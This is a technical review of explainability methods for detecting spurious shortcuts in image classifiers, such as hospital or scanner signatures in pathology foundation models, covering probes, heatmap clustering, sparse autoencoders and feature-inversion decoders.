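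For D2Neighbors, the frequency view showed that much of the unexplained background importance came from high frequencies. To test whether this mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues replaced the software that shrinks the images with a version that smooths them properly. Image quality improved, but the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. The model's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. When they added a blur at the model's input to remove the high frequencies, the score was 0.94 with the old software and 0.93 with the new.

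The paper claims to be the first to show that such effects are widespread in models that learn without labels. But at least for defect detection, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already compared explanations with the true outlines of the defects and found cases in every detector it studied.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Explanations have mostly succeeded when the signal had a recognisable shape, such as a tag or a logo, and appeared in the images that people inspected. The map also has to explain the right class. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a tag is linked to the pre-puberty class, the map should be computed for that class.

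People can sometimes find a fault without knowing the exact signal in advance. Nobody told Kauffmann and colleagues about the writing or the high frequencies, but they were experts who were looking for faults and had chosen methods to reveal them. Most participants in the user study had less experience, and half of them had no reason to suspect a fault. The frequency case shows that the type of explanation has to fit the fault. The pixel maps were correct, but the problem with fine detail became clear only in a picture that separated fine detail from coarse.

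The convincing cases also include a test that changes the data. Heatmaps of normal models often mark tags too, so a highlighted tag is best treated as a suspicion to check by adding the tag to other images or removing it. Deciding whether a signal is spurious also takes knowledge of the subject. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that dealing with such faults often takes a lot of expert labelling, and proposes automating part of it.

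Comparing a model with others can help when the signal isn't visible. For example, networks can determine a person's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three models: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex. The method divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their average importance to each model, and combines the rankings over the whole test set. If the tested model's ranking is closer than the balanced model's to the sex classifier's ranking, the tested model may be relying on sex.

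This method finds patterns that nobody could see in a single map, and it can distinguish local signals from diffuse ones. But it requires labels for the suspected attribute, so it can't find a fault that nobody has thought of. It also still compares only locations, so if one model relies on the scanner's extra brightness and a balanced model relies on the lesion's shape, the lesion could be the most important region for both, and their rankings could be identical.

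## Looking for patterns in the model's latent space

The classifier that mistakes a bright scan for a malignant one produces the same heatmap whichever scanner took the image. But a plot of brightness for 500 benign lesions from both scanners shows two groups, one near 0.5 and one near 0.7, and colouring the points by scanner shows that each group comes from a different scanner. A single scan couldn't reveal this, because a brightness of 0.7 looks unusual only when compared with other scans.

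A real model represents each image as a vector of hundreds of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning. Researchers can still compare the vectors of many images, look for groups, and test whether the vectors contain information irrelevant to the task. Much of the recent evidence comes from pathology, where models analyse microscope images of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves traces in the images that are unrelated to the disease.

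### Neighbours in latent space

A simple analysis asks which images have similar vectors. This is what de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, did for ten pathology foundation models, which are large models that developers train on many tissue images and then adapt to various tasks. They used 2,000 small crops of slides, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each crop, they found the 50 others whose vectors were closest in direction, and computed a robustness index:

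R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all the crops. If the average crop has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, R is 0.75.

Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, worse than its predecessor Phikon (0.84). Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1 (1.2). A model with completely random vectors would also score about 1, because two random crops in this dataset share a cancer type as often as they share a centre (21% of the time). The index shows whether cancer type or centre dominates a model's vectors, but not how much information they contain about either.

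De Jong and colleagues also plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which shows each image as a point and keeps images with similar vectors close together. The method doesn't use labels, so the researchers could colour the points afterwards, once by cancer type and once by centre. For Phikon-v2, the points formed almost perfect clusters by centre but much weaker clusters by cancer type.

Such pictures are easy to over-interpret because a flat page can't preserve all the distances. In three dimensions, four points can all be 1 apart, like the corners of a triangular pyramid. On a page, the closest arrangement is something like a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of 1.41, so two pairs look further apart than the rest. With hundreds of dimensions, the distortion can be much worse. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that UMAP, a similar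 method, tended to break one large group into several, which could suggest patterns that don't exist. It is safer to treat a cluster on the page as tentative and check it using distances in the full latent space, as the robustness index does.

Nearest neighbours can also help to find near-duplicates across the training and test sets, because such images usually have almost identical vectors.

### Does a nearby vector mean a similar image?

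All of this assumes that images with similar vectors have something in common. Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, tried to break that assumption with photographs of the retina. They took an image x₀ and a target image with a different diagnosis, then looked for a small change Δ to the pixels that minimises

½‖f(x₀ + Δ) − f(x_target)‖²

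where f gives the model's vector for an image. They computed the gradient of this distance with respect to the pixels, adjusted the pixels a little, cut back any change above a fixed limit, and repeated the process, often more than a thousand times.

The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but their vectors had moved most of the way to the target. On one dataset, their average cosine similarity was 0.84 to the target's vector and only 0.34 to the original's, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 81.3% to about 5–6%. On a second dataset, where the model only had to separate healthy from diseased eyes, accuracy fell from 87.2% to about 27%.

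Shams and colleagues go too far in concluding that the representations are not semantically meaningful. The same vectors supported 81.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so they must contain a lot of information about the disease. The experiment shows that someone with access to the model can find misleading images, but not that a camera would ever produce one. For an audit of ordinary images, neighbours in latent space are still informative. They may not look alike to a doctor, though, so it helps to open some of the images in a cluster.

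### Probes for the hospital

A linear probe tests whether the vectors contain one particular piece of information. Researchers run the model on many images, leave its weights alone, and train a simple classifier to predict the hospital from the vectors. For two hospitals, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

where z is the image's vector, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and p is the probability that the image comes from the first hospital. If the probe is accurate on new images, the vectors contain the hospital in a form that a simple classifier can read. The new images should come from different patients, because a probe that has already seen part of a slide may recognise the tissue instead of the hospital's signature.

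These are some of de Jong and colleagues' results:

| Model | Robustness index | Cancer type correct | Medical centre correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |

Always guessing a centre or cancer type with the most crops would be right 25% of the time. The probe for centre was right much less often with one older model, SRA (69.2%), but the probe for cancer type was also right only 48.6% of the time. A low score for centre therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is good, since a model that represents everything badly will also have one.

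De Jong and colleagues noticed that models with better scores for cancer type also tended to have better scores for the centre, and they ask whether the cancer predictions rely on the centre's signature. The predictions might, but the correlation isn't enough to tell, because models that capture more detail of every kind would also score better on both.

A probe can also find information that hardly affects the nearest neighbours. Suppose each vector has two entries, one that is +10 for tumour and −10 for healthy tissue, and one that is +1 or −1 depending on the hospital. Two tumour images are always closer than a tumour image and a healthy one, so the neighbours reflect the disease. A probe can still identify the hospital perfectly from the second entry. Something like this probably happens in Virchow2. Its index was the best of the ten, and its nearest neighbours predicted cancer type better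 than centre, yet a linear probe could identify the centre very accurately.

Later work confirmed these findings on more data. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with the PathoROB benchmark and found robustness deficits in all of them. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the benchmark has about 100,000 crops from 34 medical centres, and probes identified the centre each crop came from with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites the study's preprint for robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877 and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and amount of training data.

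More data helps, but it hasn't removed the signature. Kömen and colleagues point out that developers train these models without labels, using methods meant to capture any difference between images. This training doesn't separate differences in tissue from differences in staining.

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scores each image separately, which reveals problems that averages hide. It finds that even the better models represent some images in a way that reflects the medical centre more than the biology. It also points out that "centre" covers several causes, including the scanner, the stain and how the laboratory preserves the tissue. A probe for the centre doesn't show which of these affects the model, so replacing a hospital's scanner might not solve the problem.

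### Encoded or used

A successful probe shows that the model encodes the hospital, but the model's answer may not depend on it. Suppose an image's vector has two entries, called lesion and hospital, and two classifiers use it:

- classifier A: score = 2 × lesion + 0 × hospital
- classifier B: score = 2 × lesion + 1.5 × hospital

A probe for the hospital works equally well in both cases because it reads the same vector. But when the hospital entry changes from −1 to +1 and the lesion stays the same, A's score doesn't change and B's rises by 3.

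B's fault can be hard to notice because an obvious lesion, with a value of 1, gets a positive score at both hospitals (3.5 at the first and 0.5 at the second). A faint lesion, with a value of 0.5, scores 2.5 at the first hospital but −0.5 at the second, so the second hospital would send the patient home.

If researchers know the direction v that represents the hospital, they can calculate a classifier's sensitivity to it as ∇f · v, where ∇f is the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the vector. Here v is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is 0 for A and 1.5 for B. TCAV uses the same calculation for concepts the user chooses.

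Finding the right v is harder when hospital and disease are correlated in the data. If nearly all the cancer images come from one hospital, the direction that separates the hospitals will also partly separate cancer from healthy tissue, and a good classifier would then look sensitive to the hospital. Delzer and Bender therefore advise computing the direction from images of a single class, such as cancer images from both hospitals, although this requires enough cancer images from the hospital where they are rare.

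The pathology studies also contain some evidence that information about the centre affects predictions. De Jong and colleagues built a classifier that gives each crop the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked whether the neighbours that had voted for the wrong answer came from the same centre as the crop. If the centre made no difference, 20% of them would. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

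This matters for systems that search for similar cases, because they compare whole vectors, including the information about the hospital. With suitable training data, a classifier can learn to ignore that information, as A does. In a case BIFOLD describes, a model instead learned from its training data to associate one hospital with healthy tissue, and it confidently classified a clearly malignant crop from that hospital as normal.

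Delzer and Bender measured how severe this problem can be. They trained a small convolutional network to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, one with pinker images and one with more purple ones. In 98% of the training images, cancerous tissue came from one hospital and healthy tissue from the other. The network was right 99% of the time on a validation set with the same imbalance, but only 55.3% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each combination of hospital and diagnosis. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 9.2%. A network that used only the hospital would score 50% on that test set and 0% on the worst combination, so this network relied on the hospital almost completely.

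In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, however, researchers varied the staining and the scanner in controlled experiments on soft-tissue tumours. Several foundation models, including UNI-v2 and Virchow, still performed fairly well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. De Jong and colleagues had found strong hospital signatures in models from the UNI and Virchow families. The signature seems to do less harm when it doesn't predict the diagnosis in the training data, though the experiments didn't vary everything that differs between hospitals.

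Another test of use is to remove the hospital direction from the vectors and see what happens. One method, P-ClArC, replaces each vector z with

z′ = z − (v·z)v + (v·m)v

where v has length 1 and m is the average vector of images without the suspected signal. In the small example, this gives every image the same hospital value, so B's score can no longer change with the hospital. When Delzer and Bender applied P-ClArC to the breast cancer network, with correct hospital labels, its accuracy on the balanced test rose from 55.3% to 72.1%. They also trained the later layers a little more, which may account for part of the gain. The method works best if the hospital and lesion directions are at right angles, since otherwise it removes some of the lesion too.

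### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

Probes need a label for the suspected signal, which is often unavailable. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). SpRAy instead looks for groups among the heatmaps. If a model recognises most horses by their shape and some by a tag, the two kinds of heatmap should form separate groups.

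The method first makes a heatmap for every image, usually with relevance propagation, and often shrinks it to reduce noise. It then scores the similarity of heatmaps h_i and h_j, for example as

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, two heatmaps that both mark the tag and are 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.88. A heatmap of the tag and one of the horse that are 3 apart have a similarity of 0.01. SpRAy usually keeps only the scores between near neighbours and sets the rest to zero.

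The next step turns these scores into coordinates. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with the total of each row of S, the method computes

L = I − D⁻¹S

and takes the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per image, that L only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue.) Suppose there are four heatmaps, two of the horse and two of the tag, with no similarity between the pairs. Then (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are both eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero. Reading off one number from each, the horse heatmaps get the coordinates (1, 0) and the tag heatmaps get (0, 1). With real heatmaps, the groups are less tidy, so a clustering program or a person looking at a t-SNE plot has to separate them.

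Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of classifier, not a deep network, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photograph collection. Some of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in the corner that gave their source, and the classifier used the tag to recognise horses. A heatmap of one tagged photograph would also have shown this, but someone would have had to choose that photograph, whereas SpRAy processes all of them and groups the tagged ones together. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* has since recreated the analysis with the program ViRelAy, which lets a person browse the groups and the heatmaps behind them.

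#### An independent test

Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on harder cases. Each dataset had two classes of 500 images, and in each class only 10 images broke the link between the class and a spurious signal. The table shows how many images SpRAy assigned to each of these rare groups, and how many of those belonged there.

| Task | Spurious signal | Rare group in the first class | Rare group in the second class |
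|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 10, all correct | 11, of which 9 correct |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 30, of which 6 correct | 12, of which 7 correct |
| Breast cancer or not | Colour difference between two hospitals | No usable result | 11, of which 8 correct |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable result | No usable result |

SpRAy's first watermark group of 30 images contained six of the ten rare watermarked ones, while 30 random images would contain 0.6 on average. Delzer and Bender regard this 20% accuracy as very poor, which it is for labeling data, but someone who looked through the group would have a fair chance of noticing the watermark.

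A more serious problem is that the researchers drew the groups by hand on the plots, after trying many settings and layers, because automatic clustering almost never worked. They knew which signal they were looking for and how common it was, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups. The horse photographs may also have been an easy case, because a tag is either there or not. In the watermark test, every face had a watermark and only its boldness varied.

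Some of the failures may still be useful findings. In the breast cancer images, SpRAy sometimes picked out a few with a black bar that happened to appear only in the healthy class. In the blond-hair task, it grouped faces by background colour. The researchers had not planted either pattern and didn't test whether the networks relied on them, but an auditor would want to know about both.

SpRAy also shares the limitations of the heatmaps it uses. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, note that such maps can miss a model's sensitivity to colour or size and can't highlight something that is absent. In the brightness example, clustering the pixel heatmaps wouldn't separate the two scanners, because their rescaled maps are identical. Using relevance scores from an internal layer can help, since different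 units there may respond to different properties of the same region. Delzer and Bender found that the best layer depended on the signal. Background brightness formed clearer groups in a middle layer, while the more complex signals usually needed one of the last two layers. Good clusters sometimes came from poor-looking heatmaps, and good-looking heatmaps didn't reliably produce them.

### Sparse autoencoders

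Clustering puts each image in one group, but an image can have several notable properties at once, such as a pink stain, a fold in the tissue and a tumour. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes an internal vector x from the model, computes a longer list of feature values h, and rebuilds the vector from them:

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature in the latent space. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

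‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is λ times the sum of the feature values, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features for each image. Researchers usually fix the length of each column at 1, because otherwise training could reduce this penalty by making the feature values tiny and the columns huge.

Suppose x is (3, 3) and λ is 0.1. With features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder needs a value of 3 for each, and the penalty is 0.6. With a feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), it needs only a single value of 4.24, and the penalty is 0.42. If many images share this pattern, perhaps because they have the same stain, training tends to give it its own feature. A person can then look at the images where the feature is strongest and try to name it.

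The penalty also makes features appear weaker than they are. If the true strength of a single feature is a, the value of h that minimises (a − h)² + λh is a − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, every feature comes out 0.05 too weak, and one with a strength below 0.05 disappears. The explanation could therefore omit a faint scanner signature that the classifier still uses.

Retraining the autoencoder can also change the features, because training starts from random numbers and quite different sets of features can give almost the same loss. One run might produce a single feature for pink staining, while another might produce separate features for pink staining in dense tissue and in loose tissue. A feature that appears in several runs is a safer basis for a conclusion than one that appears once.

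Finding a feature for the hospital, like finding it with a probe, doesn't show that the model uses it. Changing the feature's value and running the rest of the model is a better test, but it needs a control. In Varma and colleagues' work on autoencoders for DINOv2, for example, removing the most active register features disturbed the model barely more than removing the least active ones.

### Cleaning training data with a concept dictionary

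Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, proposed learning such features from the images instead of the latent space. Their method, DictXAI, describes an image x as a combination of small patterns d_j, such as pen strokes, by choosing the amounts α_j that minimise

½‖Σ_j α_j d_j − x‖² + λ Σ_j |α_j|

This is nearly the same loss as before, but x is now the image itself, and the method solves the problem separately for each image instead of training an encoder. It adds the remainder as one extra pattern, so the patterns sum exactly to the original image and the model's output doesn't change.

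The method can then divide each pixel's relevance among the patterns that produced the pixel. For example, if a pen stroke contributes 0.6 of a pixel's value of 0.8 and a watermark contributes the other 0.2, the method splits a relevance of 4 into 3 for the stroke and 1 for the watermark. An ordinary heatmap would show only the total of 4. Because the patterns are parts of the images rather than of any one model, researchers can also use the same dictionary to compare models with different designs.

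Schnake and colleagues used this to clean faulty training data. They added a watermark to every training image of a 6 in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The watermark came in three versions: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line whose position varied, and a small signature in the corner. They trained a small network on the marked data and ranked the patterns by how much of their relevance fell on the watermark. Then they removed the highest-ranked patterns from the training images, trained a new network on the edited images, and tested it on digits where the watermark was equally common in every class.

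| Watermark | Patterns removed at the best result | Accuracy below that of a network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 2.8% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 0.0 |
| Signature | 1.0% | 0.2 |

Four of the other methods tested, including one based on frequencies, did no better than the faulty network on the stripe and the dotted line. They often damaged the digits along with the watermark, whereas DictXAI left only a faint trace of it. Cleaning the data also has an advantage over repairing one network, because any network later trained on the cleaned data will benefit.

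The results depend on help that a real auditor wouldn't have. The researchers gave every method a mask showing where the watermark was, as a stand-in for a person who had already found it. They also tried many amounts of removal and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which makes the gaps in the table look smaller than they would be if someone had to choose the amount in advance. The experiment is good evidence that a dictionary can separate a watermark from the digit underneath it, but it didn't test whether the watermark could be found without the mask. Tissue images are also far more complicated than digits.

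### A signal with no contrast

All these methods depend on differences between images, so they can't find a fault that every image shares. If a hospital trains and tests a model only on scans from one machine, the machine's signature adds roughly the same amount to every vector, so it doesn't form a cluster. A probe can't be trained to detect the signature without scans from another machine for comparison, and a sparse autoencoder can include it in the constant b₂ rather than in a feature.

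A signal that matches the diagnosis perfectly is just as hard to find in a plot of the vectors, and the plot is more misleading. In the original training data for the brightness classifier, every malignant lesion came from the brighter scanner and every benign one from the ordinary scanner. The plot would show two clean clusters, and colouring the points by diagnosis would make it look as if the model had learned to recognise cancer. Colouring them by scanner would give the same picture. More scans from the same sources wouldn't help, but a few benign lesions from the brighter scanner would expose the problem by landing in the malignant cluster.

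## Reconstructing and editing images from the model's features

A counterfactual image is an altered version of the input that changes the model's output. If no benign lesion from the brighter scanner is available, a researcher can brighten a benign lesion in an ordinary scan and check whether the diagnosis changes. This only helps if the researcher already suspects that brightness matters, but an image generator can search for such edits automatically. Feature inversion also produces an image, but it starts from the model's internal vector and is meant to show what that vector retains.

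Classifiers A and B from the previous section take the same vector as input, with one entry for the lesion and one for the hospital, but only B uses the hospital entry. Inverting the vector therefore gives the same picture for both, perhaps including the hospital's typical colours. A counterfactual image for B could change those colours, while one for A would have to change the lesion.

### Searching for an image with matching features

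Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, look for the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where φ is the network up to a chosen layer, φ₀ contains the features of the original image, and R is a penalty for images that look unlike photographs. The search starts from random noise and uses the gradient to adjust the pixels over hundreds of small steps.

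The penalty is necessary because very different images can have similar features, as the altered retina photographs of Shams and colleagues show. One of Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties, total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 gets a penalty of 3, the row 0, 0, 1, 1 gets 1, and the gradual row 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 gets ⅓. The penalty removes speckle but also favours blur, so a blurred edge in a reconstruction may come from the penalty rather than the features.

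One study reconstructed 100 ImageNet photographs from the features at every layer of an early convolutional network. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked like photographs that got fuzzier with depth. Those from the last layers contained recognisable parts in the wrong arrangement. For example, a photograph of one flamingo came back as several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. The last layers evidently retain what the parts look like much better than where they are.

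The reconstructions' features closely matched those of the original photographs, even when the images looked quite different. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between the features of different photographs. It was 10.0% for the first layer, where the reconstruction was nearly perfect, and 8.5% for the last, where it was only a rough likeness. With a penalty 100 times weaker, the last layer's mismatch fell to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled natural ones.

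Running the search several times from different noise gives several reconstructions of the same features. If the flamingo's position varies between them, the features probably don't determine it. If something stays the same, either the features or the penalty could be responsible.

Failing to reconstruct an image from a model's features by search is only weak evidence that the features lack the necessary information. *Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructed images from the features of DINOv2's giant version with a search that uses the structure of an untrained network instead of an explicit penalty. The same method was unstable on a large CLIP model and often returned an image of a single colour. Other researchers have reconstructed photographs from the features of smaller CLIP models with a trained decoder, so the problem may be the search.

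### Training a decoder

A search has to start again for every image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, called a decoder, to predict the image from the features. The original network stays unchanged. In the simplest version, training adjusts the decoder D so that

‖x − D(φ(x))‖²

is small on average over many images. After that, a single run of D gives a reconstruction.

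Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered an image's colours and rough contours from the higher layers of an ImageNet network, and even from its predicted class probabilities. The small probabilities for classes other than the top one probably help. For example, a bird against a blue sky may get slightly higher scores for kites and aircraft than the same bird in a tree.

### Perception visualization

Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2022), in *Perception Visualization*, join a reconstruction to a heatmap, so that one picture shows both where a class-specific map is bright and what the decoder recovers there. If m is the heatmap's value at a pixel, from 0 to 1, and y is the reconstruction's value, the picture shows

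(1 − m) + m·y

where 1 is white. At m = 0 the pixel is white, and at m = 1 it shows the reconstruction unchanged. With m = 0.25 and y = 0.2, it shows 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.8, a pale version of a dark pixel.

Grad-CAM produced the heatmap, and a decoder learned to reconstruct images from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, which has a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 features at each position. The decoder could not use any earlier layer. Its training rewarded small pixel errors, similar structure, and features close to the original's when the ResNet processes the reconstruction. The last term discourages the decoder from learning to return the photograph regardless of which features the model extracted from it.

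In one example, the ResNet labelled a neon sign as a television, and the reconstruction showed a screen-like rectangle. Giulivi and colleagues suggest that the training data may have lacked neon signs, which a heatmap of the same region could not have revealed. They did not test this by adding photographs of neon signs and retraining the model.

They tested whether people could guess the model's prediction from the explanation. Students with some knowledge of machine learning saw 30 photographs, each with an explanation. The model had misclassified 14 of the photographs and classified 16 correctly, but the students didn't know which. For each photograph, the students chose from the model's prediction, three other objects and "I just can't tell". The options always included the object that was really in the photograph. One group saw Grad-CAM explanations and the other saw perception visualizations.

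| Explanation | People | Correct guesses, model wrong | Correct guesses, model right | All 30 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58 | 8.3% | 95.9% | 55.0% |
| Perception visualization | 40 | 35.0% | 75.5% | 56.6% |

The last column follows from the other two. Random guessing among the four objects would give 25%. The Grad-CAM group did much worse than that when the model was wrong, presumably because most people named the object they could see in the photograph. The reconstructions helped some people recognise the model's mistakes but made its correct predictions harder to guess, so the two groups did about equally well overall. Giulivi and colleagues recommend showing both explanations together, but did not test this.

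The result for wrong predictions is good evidence that the reconstructions contained information about the model's errors and were not just copies of the photographs. It is weaker evidence that they help with debugging, because a developer usually knows the prediction already and wants to know how to fix it. More people also seem to have abandoned the survey with reconstructions, so those who finished it may have been unusually patient.

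A decoder trained on 8,000 ImageNet photographs instead of the original training data produced similar pictures in the four examples shown. Both decoders drew a train and a television that were not in the photographs being reconstructed. This suggests that the errors come from the ResNet's features, although four examples are too few to tell how often two decoders disagree.

### Decoding current models

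Vision transformers usually give a decoder far more data. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) point out that a Base model turns an image into 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as there are colour values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The model therefore doesn't have to discard anything to make the image fit, and its training determines what it does discard.

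The researchers trained decoders on 115,000 photographs for several models, including DINOv2. They mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same design. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images, among other tasks. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four image sizes, as judged by two separate models. The extra training tasks are a plausible reason, but SigLIP2 was also trained on multilingual data, while SigLIP was trained only on English.

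Preparing the decoder's input can also remove information. Allakhverdov and colleagues rescale every patch token to length 1 before decoding to suppress outliers, so their reconstructed images can't show anything the model stores in a token's length.

#### Realistic is not the same as exact

In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that reconstructions from frozen DINOv2 features (DINOv2's weights stay fixed while the decoder is trained) are at least as good as those from SD-VAE, an autoencoder built for image generation. They measure quality with FID, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of images. FID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its original, so a decoder could shift small details in every image and still score well.

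*DecQ* (2026) compares the same kind of decoder with SD-VAE on pixel accuracy as well:

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Structural similarity (1 is perfect) | PSNR in decibels (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.61 | 0.74 | 26.90 |
| Decoder of Zheng and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.49 | 19.13 |
| DecQ | 0.47 | 0.63 | 22.76 |

PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale. A value of 26.90 corresponds to an error of about 4.5% of the full brightness range, and 19.13 to about 11%. The two models have similar FID scores, but SD-VAE's reconstructions are much more accurate.

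A better decoder can also produce a better picture, even when the features contain no more information. Zheng and colleagues improved the FID from 0.58 to 0.49 just by using a larger decoder with the same DINOv2 features.

*DecQ* recovers more detail by using the intermediate layers of DINOv2-type models. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add up the outputs of several layers, up to the last 23 for a large DINOv3, and report much better reconstructions than from the last layer alone. So when a reconstruction from the last layer is blurred, earlier layers may still hold the missing detail. But if a classifier uses only the last layer, adding earlier layers to its explanation would show detail that the classifier never receives.

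Generative models can also serve as decoders. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) gives an image generator the real DINOv2 features of a photograph, and the generator reproduces the photograph with a PSNR of 16.86, or an error of about 14% of the brightness range. The paper describes this as evidence that the features contain very good local information, but it is better evidence that they preserve the scene's layout than that they preserve exact colours or small details.

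#### Images from registers alone

*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) trained a decoder that receives the four registers of a Base DINOv2, but no patch tokens or class token. The published examples include a heron among foliage and an obelisk against a blue sky. These examples support the view that registers store information about the whole image.

However, the four registers hold 3,072 numbers in total, while the reconstruction has 196,608 colour values, so the decoder must supply most of the detail. It learned from a collection with only 100 classes, which makes the missing detail easier to predict, and the researchers chose the main examples after looking at the results. It is therefore still unclear how well the registers preserve an ordinary scene.

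### How a decoder fills gaps

Suppose a model's features record that an X-ray has a tag in the corner, but not whether the tag is white or black. In the decoder's training data, 80% of such tags are white (1) and 20% are black (0). The decoder minimizes squared error by always painting the tag light grey, at the average value of 0.8. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise describes a trained decoder as predicting the weighted average of all natural images that could have produced the features.

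A grey smear at least shows the reader that something is missing. Newer decoders often fill the gap with sharp detail instead. Zheng and colleagues, for example, also reward reconstructions that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs. That network would classify a grey tag as fake, so the decoder learns to produce a sharp white one. An X-ray with a black tag is then reconstructed with a white tag, and the reader may conclude that the model represented it as white.

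A different experiment by Allakhverdov and colleagues shows such plausible invention. They learned a single matrix that turns the features of grey photographs into features resembling those of colour photographs, and decoded the result. Skin, grass and sky got convincing colours because the matrix had captured which colours usually go with which things. The method worked less well for objects whose colour varies.

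A decoder that fills in details missing from the features is most dangerous when researchers are looking for spurious signals. If every malignant scan in the decoder's training data has a scanner mark in the corner, the decoder may draw the mark whenever the features look malignant. The picture then suggests that the classifier represents the mark, even if its features contain only the tumour. Conversely, a decoder that has rarely seen some abnormality may replace it with healthy tissue, even though the features encode it.

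### Passing the reconstruction back through the model

A simple check is to run the model on the reconstruction x̂ and compare its features φ(x̂) and prediction with those for the original image x. If the decoder has produced something that contradicts φ(x), they should differ.

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) applied this check to 10,000 reconstructions. Its decoder is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many steps. An added part steers the diffusion model using the features of a frozen classifier. The paper tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and a transformer, SwinV2. One version of the decoder received the last full grid of features, and the other received only the average of each feature over the grid.

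| Model | Cosine similarity, full grid | Same top class, full grid | Cosine similarity, averages | Same top class, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% |

The pictures made from averages still looked fairly natural. Their FID scores were 26 to 36, close to the roughly 29 the diffusion model gets when given class names. But the classifier no longer gave its original answer for about four out of five of them. Without checking the classifier's answers, someone might have accepted these pictures as showing what it had represented.

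The features were not to blame for these failures. In all three networks, the final classifier itself works from the averages, so the averages contain everything it needs for its prediction. The decoder failed to turn them into a suitable image. (The low similarities are less surprising, because they compare the grids position by position and the averages contain no positions.)

A matching prediction is weak evidence on its own. When Neukirch and colleagues gave the diffusion model only a class name, ResNet-50 assigned 68% of the images to that class, even though they contained nothing of any particular original. ResNet-50 kept its prediction for only 63% of the reconstructions from its own features, and for 77% of those from SwinV2's features. An image can therefore produce a matching prediction without showing anything specific to the model under study, so the features have to match too.

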